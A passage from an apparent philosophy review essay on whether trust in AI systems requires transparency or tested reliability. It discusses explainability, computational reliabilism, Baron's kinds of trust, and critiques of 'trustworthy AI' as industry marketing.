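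Mr X also could not be sure that his background had made no difference. Datta and colleagues claim only that three other inputs had the most influence, so race and country may also have had some. Durán and Pozzi go further and say that the classification was not due to his ethnicity or country of origin. Datta and colleagues also decline to say whether any pattern of influence is fair, and describe their method as a diagnostic tool. The chart is about the model, so it contains no evidence on whether Mr X's income was actually low.

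An explanation can also give people reason to distrust a model. A second model predicted whether people had ever been arrested. It predicted that "Mr Z", a Black man born in 1984 with no history of drug use or smoking, had been. The most influential inputs were his race, age and gender. Anyone who saw that would have good reason not to trust the model, even if its predictions were often right.

Durán and Pozzi object that seeing the inputs does not show that the output is correct. They mention a neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces, reportedly with 95 per cent accuracy. Someone could learn exactly which facial features it used and still understand nothing about the causes of crime. This is true, but the explanation is still useful, because anyone judging the system can see that its output depends on the curve of someone's mouth.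 Explanations are evidence for people who already know something about which factors should matter. A dermatologist may be reassured to see that a system classified a mole as melanoma because it was large and asymmetrical, but most patients would learn little from this.

### Critical engagement

Professionals should gain the most from explanations because they have the relevant knowledge to use them. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that transparency lets doctors and nurses treat a system a little like a colleague, by comparing its reasons for a recommendation with their own and then deciding whether to change their minds.

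In one thought experiment, a doctor favours one treatment and consults an AI system that recommends another. She sees that the recommendation rests partly on the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it and finds that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a certain genetic disease, which she had overlooked, so she changes her plan. If she had found that the link was spurious, she could have kept her original plan with more confidence.

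If the same doctor uses a black box that has a better record than human doctors, ignoring it will on average be worse for her patients. But if she defers to it, she has to act against her own judgement without knowing where that judgement went wrong. Lim and colleagues think this may somewhat compromise her integrity, and that "the accurate AI model said I should" doesn't fully explain why she chose a treatment.

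Transparency can help even when the professional and the system agree. For example, a nurse may sense that a patient who is struggling to breathe is going into cardiac arrest, but be unable to say why. If a system confirms this and shows which breathing pattern led to its prediction, she knows what to look for next time. Researchers can also learn this way. In one study of cardiac arrest, a model associated patients' outcomes with creatinine, which doctors measure in the blood, and the researchers then developed a new score that included it.

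Some explanations are much harder to learn from. Lim and colleagues discuss a system that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient, Hal, partly because he likes badminton. They suggest that badminton may indicate an active life, and that his doctor could use it to start a conversation about what he values. The conversation might be useful, but it gives neither Hal nor his doctor much reason to believe that palliative care is right for him.

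Lim and colleagues' argument gives hospitals a reason to choose transparent systems, which they must weigh against other reasons. Lim and colleagues say their argument does not make transparency necessary for the justified use of AI in medicine, and they do not claim that doctors should prefer transparent systems all things considered. They accept that testers can establish whether a system is accurate and fair by comparing its outputs with existing data, and that an opaque system may be more accurate. In an emergency, there may be no time to think about explanations. Their argument is also mainly about making better doctors. The doctor who examined the system's grounds and discovered the genetic disease was using it well, but it is not obvious that she was trusting it.

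### When checking replaces trust

One objection to the view that trust requires transparency is that, if trust means depending on something without checking each time, a user who studies an explanation every time does not trust the system. Reinhardt similarly argued that people with full information would have no need for trust.

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. They argue that explanations foster trust only if they justify a belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief then leads people to monitor it less. They argue that explanations do not do this for a doctor who uses a medical system.

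One reply is that people can inspect a system before they come to trust it. A climber may inspect a rope in the shop and then stop thinking about it on the cliff. A loan officer could spend a month learning how the scoring system treats income, debts and missed payments, decide it is sensible, and follow it from then on without reading its explanations. Her trust would still rest on transparency, even though she no longer checked.

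The reply works well for general knowledge of a system, at least until someone updates the system. It works less well for explanations of single outputs, because each case needs a new explanation. This is a problem for von Eschenbach, who says that users need explanations of single outputs but not general knowledge of the system. If the officer has to understand each score to trust it, she can never stop checking. Von Eschenbach would do better to ask that users understand the system well enough to predict what kinds of factors it will use.

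Ferrario and Loi have a different solution, in which the doctor monitors the diagnostic system instead of the patient. Explanations may help her catch its mistakes, so the patient can have more trust in the doctor and the system as a pair. They call this an apparent paradox, because people can trust AI only if they trust its users not to trust it completely. Their proposal fits the second half of von Eschenbach's argument, where the patient also trusts the doctor and leaves others to deal with the machine. Both proposals fail if doctors stop reading the explanations or cannot use them to spot errors.

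### Explaining the explanation

Another objection, from Durán and Pozzi, is that the tool producing an explanation is usually another algorithm, which may be biased, miss something important or serve the interests of whoever runs it. A bank could choose a method that makes its refusals look respectable, whether or not the explanations are faithful. It seems people need a second tool to explain the first before they can trust it, then a third to explain the second, and so on.

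Durán and Pozzi see two ways to stop this regress. People could continue until they reach a tool simple enough for humans to inspect, but by then there would be too many explanations to be useful in practice, and someone would still have to show that each one justifies the next. Or they could accept one of the tools on faith, but then transparency would not have given them the reasons for trust that it was supposed to provide.

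Where a simple model works well enough, it avoids this regress because people can understand it without a separate tool. A bank's staff can read a simple scorecard directly, for example. Lim and colleagues mention the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction, a medical model that is easy to understand and, they say, performs very well.

For black boxes, a better reply is that people can test an explanation without explaining it. *Put it to the Test* (2025) argues that explanations of AI outputs can contribute to real scientific understanding if researchers make them testable. The report on Mr X is a good candidate, because anyone with access to the model can change his marital status, run the model again and see whether the output changes. They can repeat this experiment and don't need another black box to confirm the result. Datta and colleagues also put a limit on the error from random sampling.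 With 37,000 samples, the probability that an estimate is off by 0.01 or more is below 5 per cent.

The reply makes trust in explanations depend on a test record. Supporters of computational reliabilism, who hold that signs of reliability can justify belief in a system's outputs without insight into its workings, will ask why the system itself should not earn trust in the same way. Often it can, but its forecasts can take much longer to test than an explanation. The bank can find out in an afternoon whether changing an applicant's postcode changes her score, but it may have to wait 30 years to find out whether the system's forecasts for a new 30-year loan were right.

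### Which claim survives

None of this shows that transparency causes trust. Von Eschenbach thinks the opacity of AI explains why many people do not trust it. He cites a 2020 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which fewer than half of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and four other countries said they trusted AI. But the figures he gives do not show that opacity was the reason.

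The claim that warranted trust requires transparency is defensible in a weaker form. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) grants that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, but argues that those kinds are not appropriate for AI and that the appropriate kinds do not require it. Ning Fan replied that opacity makes AI systems unfit for trust, while Robertson (2025) defends Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability*. Baron's objection is a serious problem for the first half of von Eschenbach's argument, which treats a machine much like a broker who might betray a client. It is less of a problem for the second half, since doctors and banks can act on people's behalf or fail to.

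These arguments show that transparency is needed when people care how a system reaches its outputs and no available test can establish whether it does so acceptably. In that case, someone they have reason to trust must have some insight into the system, but that person need not be the user. Where good tests are available, the arguments show that transparency is useful, but not that it is necessary.

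The claim that people are owed transparency does not depend on the points above. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) lists arguments that people need explanations to stand up for themselves, exercise autonomy, share in decisions and be subject only to legitimate power. Cheon (2025) holds that explicability serves both the warranted trust of people subject to decisions and the autonomy of the people who make them.

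Buijsman proposes that somebody must be able to explain the final decision, which is possible even when the AI is opaque. A bank could use an opaque model to flag loan applications for review, provided that a loan officer then decides each case for reasons she can state. A refused applicant would get those reasons and could dispute them, without anyone having to explain the model.

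## The case that tested reliability is enough

Buijsman's proposal allows an opaque model as long as somebody can give reasons for the final decision. A more permissive view is that people can have good grounds for trusting the model's own outputs if it has passed the right tests. The philosopher Juan Durán and several co-authors have developed this view, which they call computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) explains that supporters of transparency look for these grounds in an algorithm's functions and variables, while computational reliabilists look at how people built, tested and used it.

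### Reliable processes

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed the theory for computer simulations. They treat a computation as a long argument from inputs to a result, which is opaque to anyone who cannot access and check every step. A program that only prints "hello world" need not be opaque to an expert who knows the hardware, but nobody has the time or memory to check every step of a large simulation. If good grounds for believing a result required checking every step, scientists would not be justified in believing most simulations.

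Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine rather than by luck from a bad one, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good too. In Durán and Formanek's version, a belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. Likewise, a dermatologist would be justified in believing that a mole is cancerous if her belief came from a reliable system's classification. The system can occasionally be wrong and still count as reliable.

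This condition alone is too easy to meet. A dermatologist who believed the system only because its screen looked professional would be justified, as long as the system happened to be reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore add a second step that Goldman's theory lacks. Researchers who think a method for checking a simulation is reliable must give reasons for thinking so. This requires evidence about the checking methods, but it doesn't require anyone to follow the computation.

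The second step leads to a regress much like the one that Durán and Pozzi raise against explanation tools. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing people at random. Researchers cannot trust the results if the random number generator is faulty, so they also need grounds for trusting the generator. Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer where this chain ends. Tests and explanations both have to rely eventually on something people already accept, so the regress is a poor reason for preferring tests. Sometimes tests do end at something with good grounds for trust. The chain for a mole classifier can end with biopsies, which doctors trusted long before they used AI.

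### Four signs of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the theory to medical AI and, according to *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the same four sources. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to trust a system that classifies photographs of moles.

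Verification and validation come first. Verification checks whether the software carries out the calculation its designers intended. Engineers could check that the program doesn't distort photographs when it shrinks them, and that it gives the same result on the hospital's computers as on their own. Validation compares its results with the real world. Testers would show the system photographs it had not trained on and compare its answers with biopsy results. They would also have to decide how accurate it needs to be, and by what measure, because if 5 moles in 100 are cancerous, a system that calls every mole harmless is 95 per cent accurate but misses every cancer.

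Robustness analysis means checking whether different models agree. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of two epidemic simulations, one with a highly detailed representation of the Italian population and the other with a different structure. If models built on different assumptions give the same result, that result is less likely to be due to the assumptions of any one model. The hospital's suppliers could train several networks of different designs and see whether they pick out the same moles. Agreement would mean little if all the networks had learned from the same mislabelled photographs.

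The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations is the track record of the system and similar systems. The hospital could ask other hospitals how often the system missed a melanoma and whether any of them stopped using it. The last source is expert knowledge. Dermatologists could judge whether the diagnoses in the training data were sound. Durán and Formanek consider expertise a rather weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic, and they think verification and validation are often decisive. But they offer no way to measure how much each source contributes, so two hospitals could weigh the same evidence differently.

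Durán and Pozzi have since regrouped the signs under three headings: technical performance, scientific practice, and debate among scientists and the public. As an example of the last, they describe how a system from the company BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a promising treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the suggestion agreed to be cautious about giving it to them. They could have this debate without examining how the system worked, but the critics already knew something about the drug, and a bank's customers have no comparable research to consult about their credit scores.

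Durán and Pozzi also admit that users rarely have all the relevant signs, so users may give too much weight to the few they have. Durán and Pozzi call this "the tyranny of the few". A hospital that has only the manufacturer's accuracy figure faces this risk.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

Doctors have long accepted treatments based on their results. The philosopher Alex John London has used this history to defend opaque AI in medicine. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, recounts a similar argument, which points out that doctors routinely and successfully gave aspirin for pain before anyone understood how it worked. Uncertainty about causes is normal in medicine, the argument goes, so an AI system that nobody can explain isn't radically different from other things doctors use.

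The aspirin example shows that people can have good reason to use something without knowing how it works, so such knowledge isn't always necessary. The example gives less support to systems that have passed only a test on stored photographs. The best reason for taking aspirin is that people who take it feel better. The equivalent for the mole classifier would be a trial showing that patients do better when their dermatologists use it. Even an accurate classifier might not help patients, for instance if it mainly found cancers that the dermatologists would have found anyway.

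Aspirin also stays the same from one year to the next, while a software company can update its AI system overnight. Test results from the old version are evidence that the new one is reliable only if the update changed nothing important.

### The kinds of trust that need no explanation

Sam Baron's argument, which Fan and Robertson disagree about, depends on distinguishing kinds of trust. He discusses several of them in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian public radio program Philosopher's Zone.

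| Attitude | What it involves | Does it need explainability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance | Being willing to use a system for some purpose | No |
| Unquestioning trust | Relying on the system without constantly asking whether one should | No |
| Trust as discretionary authority | Letting the system decide on one's behalf and expecting it to work as its makers said it would | No |
| Trust in goodwill or moral commitment | Expecting the system to act out of concern or obligation | Yes, but this kind of trust does not suit current AI |

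Baron argues that people can rely on a system without an explanation of it, because they can measure its accuracy by comparing its outputs with the facts. They can also measure accuracy separately for patients in America, Australia and Europe. In Baron's view, the system need not be explainable even in principle. Baron imagines someone finding an alien device in a field. The device is very good at suggesting recipes that suit the person's tastes, and after using it for long enough, they could reasonably rely on it without any idea how it works.

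Unquestioning trust, the attitude Nguyen describes in climbers, differs from reliance only in that people stop asking whether to rely on the thing. Baron thinks a good record over time is an adequate reason to stop asking, and that people do this with most technology. When users give a system discretionary authority, they let it make a decision for them, much as someone gives a lawyer power of attorney. If the system fails, they may have a moral complaint against the people who made it, but not against the system.

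Trust in someone's goodwill, unlike trust in their reliability, is reasonable only with some understanding of their motives. Someone who leaves a cat with a friend, for example, needs that understanding to reasonably expect the friend to feel obliged to look after it. Baron thinks the same would be true of trusting an AI's goodwill, but that current systems have no minds capable of goodwill or moral commitment. People can still trust the goodwill of the designers, as they can with the makers of any technology.

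The recipe device is an unusually easy case because its user can taste every dish, and a bad one does little harm. A patient can't check a cancer diagnosis so easily, and may learn that it was wrong only when the cancer has spread. Robertson summarises Baron as claiming that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems "given a sound inductive basis". Baron's argument is convincing where such a basis exists, but he doesn't show that one exists for most of the decisions people care about.

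Baron grants that explainability makes reliance easier, even if reliance doesn't require it. He also says that someone the government tells to repay a benefit needs a better explanation than "an AI system worked it out", especially if she wants to challenge the debt. The government would owe her that explanation even if the system were nearly always right.

### Are people any more transparent?

Judges and doctors can be opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics apply a double standard if they demand detailed explanations from AI but not from people. In Strahovnik and Miklavčič's collection *Beyond Algorithms* (2025), the philosopher Vojko Strahovnik sets out the argument roughly like this:

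1. Human decision-making is not properly transparent.
2. It would be unjustified to set a higher standard for AI than for people unless there were a relevant difference.
3. There is no relevant difference.
4. So people should not expect full transparency from AI.

Martin Justin, in the same collection, describes how Zerilli and colleagues support this. Someone who decides to eat out can explain her choice by saying she was too tired to cook, and nobody expects her to describe what her neurons were doing. Some administrative decisions are equally ordinary, so officials can justify them with the same kind of everyday reasons. Officials can also be biased and make unexpected mistakes, so on this view those risks don't justify inspecting AI systems more closely.

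Justin is not convinced. It seems reasonable to ask for a more detailed justification of a parole decision, which affects a prisoner's basic rights, than of a choice about where to eat, which affects hardly anyone else. He also thinks that some AI systems are more opaque than people. A person who says that a glass stands on a table knows what glasses and tables are, but while a language model may complete the sentence correctly, researchers don't really know what information it used. Peters, by contrast, accuses Koskinen of overlooking similarities between human and AI opacity in science.

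Strahovnik accepts the second and third steps but thinks that the first rests on too pessimistic a view of human judgement. According to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people usually make moral judgements by intuition and invent their reasons afterwards. If that were generally true, asking AI for its real reasons would demand more than people can give. An older, rationalist view holds that people reason explicitly and can report every step. Strahovnik defends a position in between, which he calls chromatic rationalism. On this view, people respond to many reasons they are not consciously thinking about, and can afterwards state some of the reasons that actually moved them. A judge might decide that a witness was lying and only later, under questioning, identify the change in her story that made him suspicious.

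The right standard for AI would then be partial transparency. Strahovnik applies this to a bank that uses a neural network. An analyst could feed it made-up applicants and find simple rules that match its decisions, but he regards this as inventing reasons after the fact. He would prefer to examine which of the network's last few neurons triggered one another and recover the rules from that. If the network and the explainable method disagreed, the bank could investigate or let the explainable method's decision override the network's.

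It is doubtful that a few neurons can supply anything like a judge's reasons, because it is hard to say what rule a large network follows. Strahovnik's reply also depends on a disputed account of human psychology. But whichever account is right, the double-standard argument shows at most that people may trust AI without a complete description of its mechanism. It does not show that test results are enough, because courts do not accept judges on test results alone. Judges normally have to give reasons that a higher court can examine, and those reasons can be bad even if nobody knows what really moved the judge.

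### Justifying a decision without revealing its workings

If a court can assess a judge's stated reasons without knowing what he was thinking, perhaps AI decisions can be assessed in the same way. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that current methods of explaining AI often cannot reveal the actual reasons behind a decision or support moral and legal judgements about it. *Justifiability and AI* proposes that developers pursue justifiability as a goal in its own right. It draws on a distinction between motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. For example, a judge may refuse parole because he is tired and irritable, even though the prisoner's recent violence makes the refusal correct.

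Some philosophers go further and argue that people have more reason to rely on a system whose decisions can be justified than on one whose workings are visible. AI systems often use inputs that only correlate with what matters. If a loan officer learns that an applicant's postcode lowered her score, the officer still doesn't know whether to refuse the loan. But an officer who learns that the repayments would take 70 per cent of the applicant's income can check the figure and see why the loan is a bad idea. A second AI system could provide this justification even if the first had never calculated the figure.

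Such a justification would not be a faithful explanation, and a system could also produce one for a wrong decision. Defenders reply that arguing for a wrong decision is hard without a false premise or a bad inference, which an expert may notice. They also say that justifications should add to reliability, not replace it. Suppose two systems answer only yes or no and make independent errors. One is right 99 per cent of the time and gives no reasons, while the other is right 80 per cent of the time and justifies its answers. They will disagree in about 206 of 1,000 cases, and the more reliable system will be right in about 198 of those. The officer should normally follow the more reliable system, but not if the other system's justification is that the payslips are forged and she confirms that they are.

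Justifications work less well for detecting unfair treatment. A bank's system might require a credit score of 720 from Black applicants and 660 from white ones. The bank would tell a Black applicant with 680 that his score was below 720, which sounds reasonable unless he learns that a white applicant got the loan with 670. Defenders of justifiability would have auditors regularly compare the justifications for different decisions. That could reveal the bank's discrimination, but the applicant can't make the comparison himself.

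This requires more than computational reliabilism does, because the officer needs reasons that bear on the case in front of her. Both views allow the system's workings to stay hidden.

### Good averages and bad cases

Durán and Pozzi consider a cancer detection system that is generally reliable but wrongly classifies one patient as healthy. The system still counts as reliable on their theory, and they ask whether his doctors may keep relying on it. One mistake doesn't settle the question, because human doctors miss cancers too. It is more worrying if the system is often wrong for a particular group of patients and its average accuracy hides this.

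Suppose the mole classifier is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, including 873 of the 900 with lighter skin (97 per cent) but only 77 of the 100 with darker skin. A patient with darker skin who hears that the system is 95 per cent accurate will trust it too much. Reliabilists can reply that testers should report results separately for each group, as Baron suggests for different countries. This is good advice, but the groups soon become too small. Ten characteristics with two values each produce 1,024 groups, more than the number of patients in the test. Testers eventually have to decide which differences matter, and some insight into how the system works could help them.

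Conditions also change after testing. Goldman's good espresso machine makes tomorrow's coffee more likely to be good only if the same machine is still there and working. A hospital may buy a new camera, or a bank may test its scoring system in a boom and then use it in a recession. Repeated testing works well for moles, since a biopsy can soon show whether the system was right, but loans can take years to go bad. If the bank's staff knew that the system gave high scores to people with steady jobs in tourism, they could doubt those scores as soon as the hotels closed, before anyone missed a payment.

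### Accurate on an unacceptable basis

Durán and Pozzi's example of a neural network that identifies criminals from photographs shows another limit of reliability. They accept that the network is reliable, given its reported accuracy of 95 per cent, but deny that anyone should trust its outputs. A judge who sent a man to prison because of the curve of his nose would violate the man's rights, however often the network was right.

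Calling this network reliable is probably too generous. Suppose it is right about 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else, and the police use it in a city of 100,000 adults, 1,000 of whom are criminals. The network would correctly flag 950 criminals and wrongly flag 4,950 other people, so only 16 per cent of those it flagged would be criminals. The 95 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without details of the photographs. If the pictures of criminals came from a different source from the rest, the network could have scored well by learning to tell the sources apart.

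Still, better tests would not remove the moral objection. Durán and Jongsma accept the general point that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's action, and they say doctors must still deliberate about what to do. Computational reliabilism therefore addresses when to believe an output, but not whether a court or hospital may act on it.

The face classifier's basis for its decisions is obvious because it receives only a photograph. A system with hundreds of inputs could rely on something just as objectionable without anyone realising. Testers can look for this from outside, for example by changing one input at a time or comparing how the system treats different groups. Once they publish their findings, people know something about how the system makes decisions, which is already a form of transparency.

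### Tests that people can see

Justin reaches a similar conclusion while arguing that explainability is unnecessary. He thinks trust requires some transparency, because someone who trusts a judge to be fair must know something about her, such as her qualifications or her record in similar cases. But he denies that using an opaque AI system makes the whole process opaque. He cites ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which made the courts' process more transparent without revealing how the system works internally.

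Justin would allow a court to use such a system only if it is reliable and the court is open about what part the system plays in decisions and why the court adopted it. Judges should be able to say when they would ignore its score. If the aim is to reduce the number of people in prison, the public should also be able to ask why the government chose prediction software over, say, shorter sentences.

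Computational reliabilists should readily accept this, since Durán and Formanek require reasons for thinking that the methods of checking are reliable. But it means that even an excellent test record cannot give users warranted trust if it is secret. Users need not read the test data themselves if they have good reason to believe whoever did the testing, but they do need to know what the tests covered. If a hospital says only that its mole classifier is 95 per cent accurate, a patient with darker skin cannot tell whether the figure applies to her.

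## The case that users' trust is the wrong aim

People who want explanations and people who want test results disagree about what gives users good grounds for trust, but both think such trust is worth having. Some philosophers, computer scientists and campaigners think this is a mistake. Their conceptual argument is that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, so a campaign to win trust for AI rests on a confusion. Their political argument is that the campaign mainly serves people who want others to adopt AI, and draws attention away from what those people owe the public. Many critics make both arguments, but either could be right without the other.

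### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the conceptual argument, which they reject, in roughly these steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
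3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On one view, trusting an AI system is a category mistake, which is the philosophers' term for applying an idea to the wrong kind of thing. Unlike an accountant, a loan-scoring system can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as the number seven can't have a colour. This seems to have the awkward consequence that nobody can distrust the system either. A refused applicant who says she distrusts it would be making the same mistake as a company that advertises it as trustworthy.

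Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests AI against three accounts of trust. On the affective account, people expect the trusted party to care about them. On the normative account, they expect it to do what it ought to do, and hold it responsible if it doesn't. AI systems fit neither account. They do fit the rational account, on which trusting something means estimating how likely it is to perform and acting on that estimate. But Ryan argues that this is only reliance, since a person who miscalculated the odds has no reason to feel betrayed. According to Durán and Pozzi, Ryan wants people to say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI", or drop the phrase altogether.

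*No One Should Trust AI* (Bryson, 2018) argues that if developers build AI so that people can always find out who is at fault, people won't need to trust it, and that developers should build it this way. Bryson also describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. The peer condition seems too strong, since small children trust their parents. Her point about fault is more persuasive. She compares software companies with carmakers, who have to answer for accidents involving their autonomous cars, as Freiman explains in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’* (2022). Like AI systems, organisations are complex, but many keep logs of who did what and why.

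Bryson's proposal requires a lot of transparency, mainly so that investigators can trace responsibility. It doesn't entirely remove the need for trust. If a system misses a patient's melanoma, she may know whom to sue, but she still had to depend on the system before it made that mistake.

Durán and Pozzi discuss two other critics, DeCamp and Tilburt, who fear that talk of trusting AI could reduce trust in doctors, since doctors may sometimes be less accurate than the machines. Patients might then forget that they also trust doctors for their motives. This is a prediction about patients, so it needs evidence as well as an analysis of the word "trust".

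Some defenders of trust in AI think AI systems have intentions in some sense. According to Durán and Pozzi, Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to these systems, and compare them to the Berlin key, which its owner cannot remove from the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps to make people lock up, Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a weak sense. They think discriminatory results give people a reason not to trust an AI system's "intentions", while being able to interpret how a system works gives people a reason to trust it. But an agent this minimal doesn't seem able to owe anybody anything. A tenant who hates the Berlin key, for example, can blame only the landlord who chose it.

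A different reply appeals to ordinary experience. Al's *(E)-Trust and Its Function* rejects three versions of it: some people feel trust towards AI, people trust other non-humans such as animals and institutions, and trust in AI may be a distinctive attitude that need not resemble trust between people. The feeling alone proves little, since people also get angry with printers. Institutions are a doubtful comparison because they are made up of people who can keep or break commitments. The third version is more promising, but its defenders have to say what the attitude is.

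### Relying without checking

Ferrario and colleagues define trust without mentioning motives. In their account, as Durán and Pozzi describe it, a doctor who starts using a system for treatment recommendations at first only relies on it, updating her beliefs about it as she watches how it performs. After enough good results, she uses it without looking for further evidence, and she then has "simple trust". Zanotti and colleagues add that her trust is "reflective" if she also believes that it is justified. In the most complete form, "paradigmatic" trust, she relies on the system without monitoring it and considers it trustworthy.

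This makes trust in AI possible, but Durán and Pozzi doubt that simple trust is more than reliance. People rely on many things without monitoring them, such as the floor. If simple trust were enough for trust, Kant's neighbours would trust him as soon as they stopped checking his walks against a clock, but Baier used them as an example of people who only relied on him. Ferrario and colleagues could accept this result, much as Nguyen accepts that climbers trust ropes. But Ryan could then agree with their description of the doctor and object only to the word "trust".

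Simple trust also describes the doctor rather than the system. A doctor who is too busy to check has it as much as one who stopped checking after a year of careful comparison. A company could therefore produce simple trust by tiring users out, which makes it a poor target.

In this account, transparency matters most before a person trusts a system, as it did for the loan officer who studied the scoring system for a month. Once the doctor trusts her system, she mainly needs to know when to start checking it again, for instance after the developers update it or another hospital finds a serious error.

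### Giving a system discretion

Philip Nickel argues that giving a system discretionary authority, or letting it decide something, counts as trust only if people expect that it will work as intended and that it ought to. Ferrario and colleagues leave out the second expectation, which is a moral one. Durán and Pozzi also describe Nickel's account, and Baron discusses discretionary authority as one kind of trust.

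Suppose a hospital has a system that estimates how likely patients are to need intensive care after surgery. A doctor who uses the estimates to help decide which patients need a bed hands over part of a judgement she used to make herself. She expects the system to do what its designers made it to do. Nickel says that the doctor trusts the designers "through the AI application". The designers have a moral obligation to make sure the system works as intended and respects values such as fairness.

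This explains why the system's failure can feel worse than a lamp's, without assuming that the system has a mind. It also explains why giving up discretion is serious, since the patients still depend on somebody's judgement. Durán and Pozzi object that it's unclear who or what is ultimately being trusted. If the designers have all the obligations, perhaps the doctor trusts only them, a question Nickel leaves open.

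On Nickel's account, the doctor most needs to know what the system is for and who has promised that it will do it. If the designers built it for adults having planned operations, they have made no commitment about children after car accidents, and a doctor who uses it for them is like Hawley being cross about a reminder nobody had agreed to give. The doctor can know all this without understanding how the system calculates its estimates, but she needs test results to judge whether the designers have kept their promise.

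### Trusting the makers instead

Margit Sutrop removes Nickel's uncertainty by saying that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. The philosopher Joseph Pitt, who called technology "humanity at work", defended the same idea about technology in general. In Freiman's example, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse as she crosses it is trusting the people who built and maintain it. Reducing trust in AI to trust in people is compatible with the conceptual argument and still gives the phrase "trust in AI" a sensible meaning.

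Durán and Pozzi object that many AI systems learn and adapt, so their makers cannot always foresee what they will do. In *The Elephant in the Room*, a textbook chapter, the computer scientist Stephen Marsh gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that soon began posting racist messages. Marsh thinks nobody was really to blame, because Tay's experiences changed it from the moment of its release. But Microsoft chose to let Tay learn from strangers in public, and people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they don't foresee exactly how it will turn out, so Bryson's comparison with carmakers seems right here.

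A more serious difficulty is that people can view a product and its makers differently. A patient may think a hospital's engineers are honest and conscientious but doubt that their first system works. She may also rely happily on a navigation app from a company she considers greedy. Trust in the makers therefore doesn't settle whether to rely on their product.

The reduction gives most weight to what Walmsley calls outward transparency, which concerns the people behind a system. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, whose work Freiman reviews, ask for more. They allow trust in AI only if it includes trust in the humans involved, and they set four conditions. The system must be reliable and must take account of the interests of the people who trust it, especially the most vulnerable. Somebody must also monitor its limitations, and people must receive information about its inner workings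 and goals, including any financial interests. They are sceptical of attempts to sell trustworthy AI as a ready-made label, because they think the public must help decide what deserves trust.

### Who gains from users' trust

Even if one of these replies succeeds and people can trust AI, or at least its makers, companies and governments might still be wrong to pursue that trust. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group, made this criticism in 2019. Freiman quotes him as calling the story of trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". Metzinger thought its real purpose was to develop future markets, with debates about ethics as decoration. He and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member, later wrote that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

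Metzinger also argued that "trustworthy AI" is "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. But Ryan's suggestion to call it "reliable AI" wouldn't address Metzinger's political concern. He warned that good, robust technology would help an unethical company or government behave unethically more effectively. A company could also advertise its AI as "reliable" just as easily as "trustworthy".

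The non-profit organisation AlgorithmWatch criticised the expert group's draft guidelines of December 2018 in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, written mainly by Michele Loi, who later worked with Ferrario. Loi notes that 24 of the group's 52 members represented business, 17 were academics and only 5 came from civil society. The main complaint is that the draft left unclear who was supposed to trust whom, and what "trustworthy" added to "reliable" or "ethical".

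Loi also points out that people who trust AI are unlikely to ask many questions about it. Transparency can still have a supporting role, but if a company wins users' trust, few of them may read what it publishes.

Bareis argues in *The trustification of AI* (2024) that the EU has used trust as a selling point without defining it. The AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, and providers carry out some of these assessments themselves. A declaration that a system meets EU standards serves as a mark of trustworthiness. Bareis finds this slightly circular, since AI seems to become trustworthy because the EU has regulated it. Users still have to trust the providers and assessors. Bareis sees some value in trust, because widespread distrust is harmful, but regards some distrust as healthy because it helps citizens notice badly made systems and empty rhetoric.

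None of this proves that the guidelines were mere marketing. Business had many seats in the group, and Reinhardt found that most guidelines value trust as a means to something else. But a company that publishes its error rates to win customers has still published them. Metzinger himself called the European initiative the best platform anywhere for the next phase of the discussion. Critics of "ethics washing" say companies use ethical debates to delay strict rules. But according to Zanotti and colleagues, these guidelines inspired the proposal for the AI Act, which is binding law, although legislators have since postponed its high-risk rules.

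The political argument is more convincing as a criticism of measuring success by how much people trust AI, because a company can raise that trust by hiding a fault as well as by fixing it.

### Trust enforcement and trust empowerment

The political argument is compatible with telling people a lot about AI. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, distinguish trust enforcement, which means presenting selected facts so that people will trust a system, from trust empowerment, which means giving people all the relevant facts and letting them decide how much to trust it. They credit the terms to Dwyer, probably the design researcher Natasha Dwyer, although their reference list cites a marketing paper by a different Dwyer.

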